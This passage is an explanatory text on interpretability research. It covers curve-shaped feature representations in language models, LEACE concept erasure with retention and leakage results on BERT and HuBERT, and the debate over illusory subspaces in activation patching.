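To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They then changed the activation vector's position on the circle and left the rest of the vector alone. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a question about another day. The circle therefore carries most of the information that later layers use to identify the day in these tasks.

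Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a theory of curves like these. They treat each value of a feature such as colour or date as a point in a space with its own distances. In their account, the model places similar values at small angles to each other. They also argue that the length of the shortest path along the resulting curve, unlike the straight-line distance, reflects the distance between the values. They found support for these predictions in text embeddings and in the activations of language models.

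*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, uses curves to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters already in the current line along a curve that twists through about six dimensions. Some attention heads rotate this curve relative to a second curve, which represents the line width, so that the two line up when little space is left. The model then compares the remaining space with the length of the next word, and at that point a flat boundary can separate "break" from "continue".

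Because the curve twists through six dimensions, it can keep neighbouring counts similar and distant ones distinct without making the vectors long. On a straight line, 150 counts would have to be either very close together or spread over a long distance. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the account by intervening on the relevant subspaces, which changed the model's line breaks.

In these cases, each curve lies in a subspace of a few dimensions, so the two descriptions are compatible. Researchers who fitted only the subspace would have found the right part of the layer, but not what each position in it represents. A region classifier could detect any one day or range of counts but would not describe their order.

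### Erasing a concept

One way to test whether a network uses a concept is to erase it. The erasure has to remove all of the concept and as little else as possible. LEACE, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced in 2023, rests on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat guessing if, and only if, every value of the concept has the same mean activation vector. LEACE makes the means equal with the smallest possible change to the activations. For a yes-or-no concept, its projection is

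P = c cᵀ Σ⁻¹ / (cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c), where c = Cov(h, t)

and it replaces h with h − P(h − μ), where μ is the mean of all the activation vectors. The vector Σ⁻¹c is the detecting direction and c is the encoding direction. LEACE therefore measures the concept along one direction and subtracts it along the other.

In the two-unit example, deleting the detecting direction (1, −1) in the ordinary way leaves h₁ + h₂. This sum is −4 or 4 without the concept and −3 or 5 with it, so a threshold can still classify three of the four cases correctly. Deleting the encoding direction leaves only h₂, which contains no information about the concept, but reading the concept from the encoding direction alone is unreliable, as shown earlier. With LEACE, the concept can be read without error from Ph = (h₁ − h₂, 0), and the remainder, (h₂, h₂), contains no information about it.

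Naowarat and colleagues compared five ways of estimating a concept's subspace in the language model BERT and the speech model HuBERT. Each entry below gives retention, which is a linear probe's accuracy inside the subspace, and then leakage, which is its accuracy on what remains. The speech sounds are the 39 basic sounds of English, and the speaker probes classify 40 people.

| Estimator | Gender in BERT | Speech sounds in HuBERT | Speakers in HuBERT |
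|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 / 98.7 | 87.0 / 85.6 | 47.3 / 63.0 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 99.3 / 99.0 | 82.5 / 86.0 | 48.8 / 63.6 |
| PCA of class means | 99.2 / 58.2 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.1 / 54.3 |
| Covariance with the labels | 99.1 / 58.6 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.0 / 54.4 |
| LEACE | 99.3 / 58.6 | 82.6 / 29.6 | 48.9 / 54.4 |
| Random subspace | 60.3 / 99.1 | 57.9 / 87.6 | 7.5 / 77.4 |
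| Whole layer / guessing | 99.1 / 53.5 | 87.8 / 7.8 | 79.9 / 2.7 |

The first two methods estimate detecting directions, which retain the concept well, but removing them leaves most of the concept behind. The next two estimate encoding directions, and removing these eliminates much more of it. LEACE's retention nearly matches that of linear discriminant analysis, and its leakage nearly matches that of the covariance method, as its formula predicts.

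LEACE's guarantee holds only for the data used to fit it. On new data, a probe still identified speech sounds with 29.6% accuracy after erasure, compared with the 7.8% expected from guessing. Speaker identity was harder to erase because the estimators had been fitted to 40 other people. When Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE to 1,172 speakers and allowed 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, speaker leakage fell to 6.9%. But the subspace then also held most of the information about speech sounds. A probe limited to that subspace identified them with a 30.2% error rate, compared with 89.0% when the subspace had 40 dimensions. Speaker identity, which has unlimited possible values, doesn't seem to fit into a small subspace of its own.

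Erasing one concept can also damage another. A probe for gender in BERT had an error rate of 0.9% on the full vector and about 15% after LEACE erased the person's profession. If a model then did worse at a task, the loss of gender information might be partly responsible. A model could also keep doing well because it still uses the erased concept, since LEACE only prevents linear classifiers from detecting it. For the two circles with radii 1 and 2, the class means are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing, and a later nonlinear layer could still separate the circles.

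### Patching and its illusions

*Patching* changes a concept instead of removing it. It works like the earlier experiment that copied vectors between images of black shapes, except that the researcher copies only the part inside a chosen subspace. If the answer changes to match the copied concept, the network appears to use that subspace for the concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that this conclusion can be wrong.

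Suppose a layer has two units and the rest of the network reads only the second. The first unit is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and the second is always 0, so the network doesn't use this layer for the concept. Patching along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a run with the concept, (1, 0), into a run without it, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1). The second unit is now active, and the network's output changes as if the concept had been present.

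The diagonal combines a direction that carries the concept but doesn't affect the output with one that affects the output but normally never varies. Patching either unit alone changes nothing. The diagonal would pass a probe, since the concept is readable along it. It would also seem to pass a deletion test, because removing it from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which changes the second unit too. Makelov and colleagues found examples in GPT-2 small, in a task about which person a sentence refers to, and in the larger GPT-2 XL, in a factual recall task. The risk is greatest when an algorithm searches for the subspace that changes the answer most, since that search would favour such a diagonal.

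In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it would also include some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues observed to the way those subspaces were trained and evaluated.

A subspace can be genuine even if part of it has no effect on later layers. If the concept changed both units together, from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), patching along the diagonal would reproduce exactly what happens in an ordinary run. The first unit would still have no effect, but patching the second alone would change the answer. Two useful checks are therefore whether patching only the part that affects later layers changes the output, and whether that part differs between ordinary inputs with and without the concept. The diagonal in the first example fails both checks, even though the concept can be decoded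 from it and patching along it changes the output.
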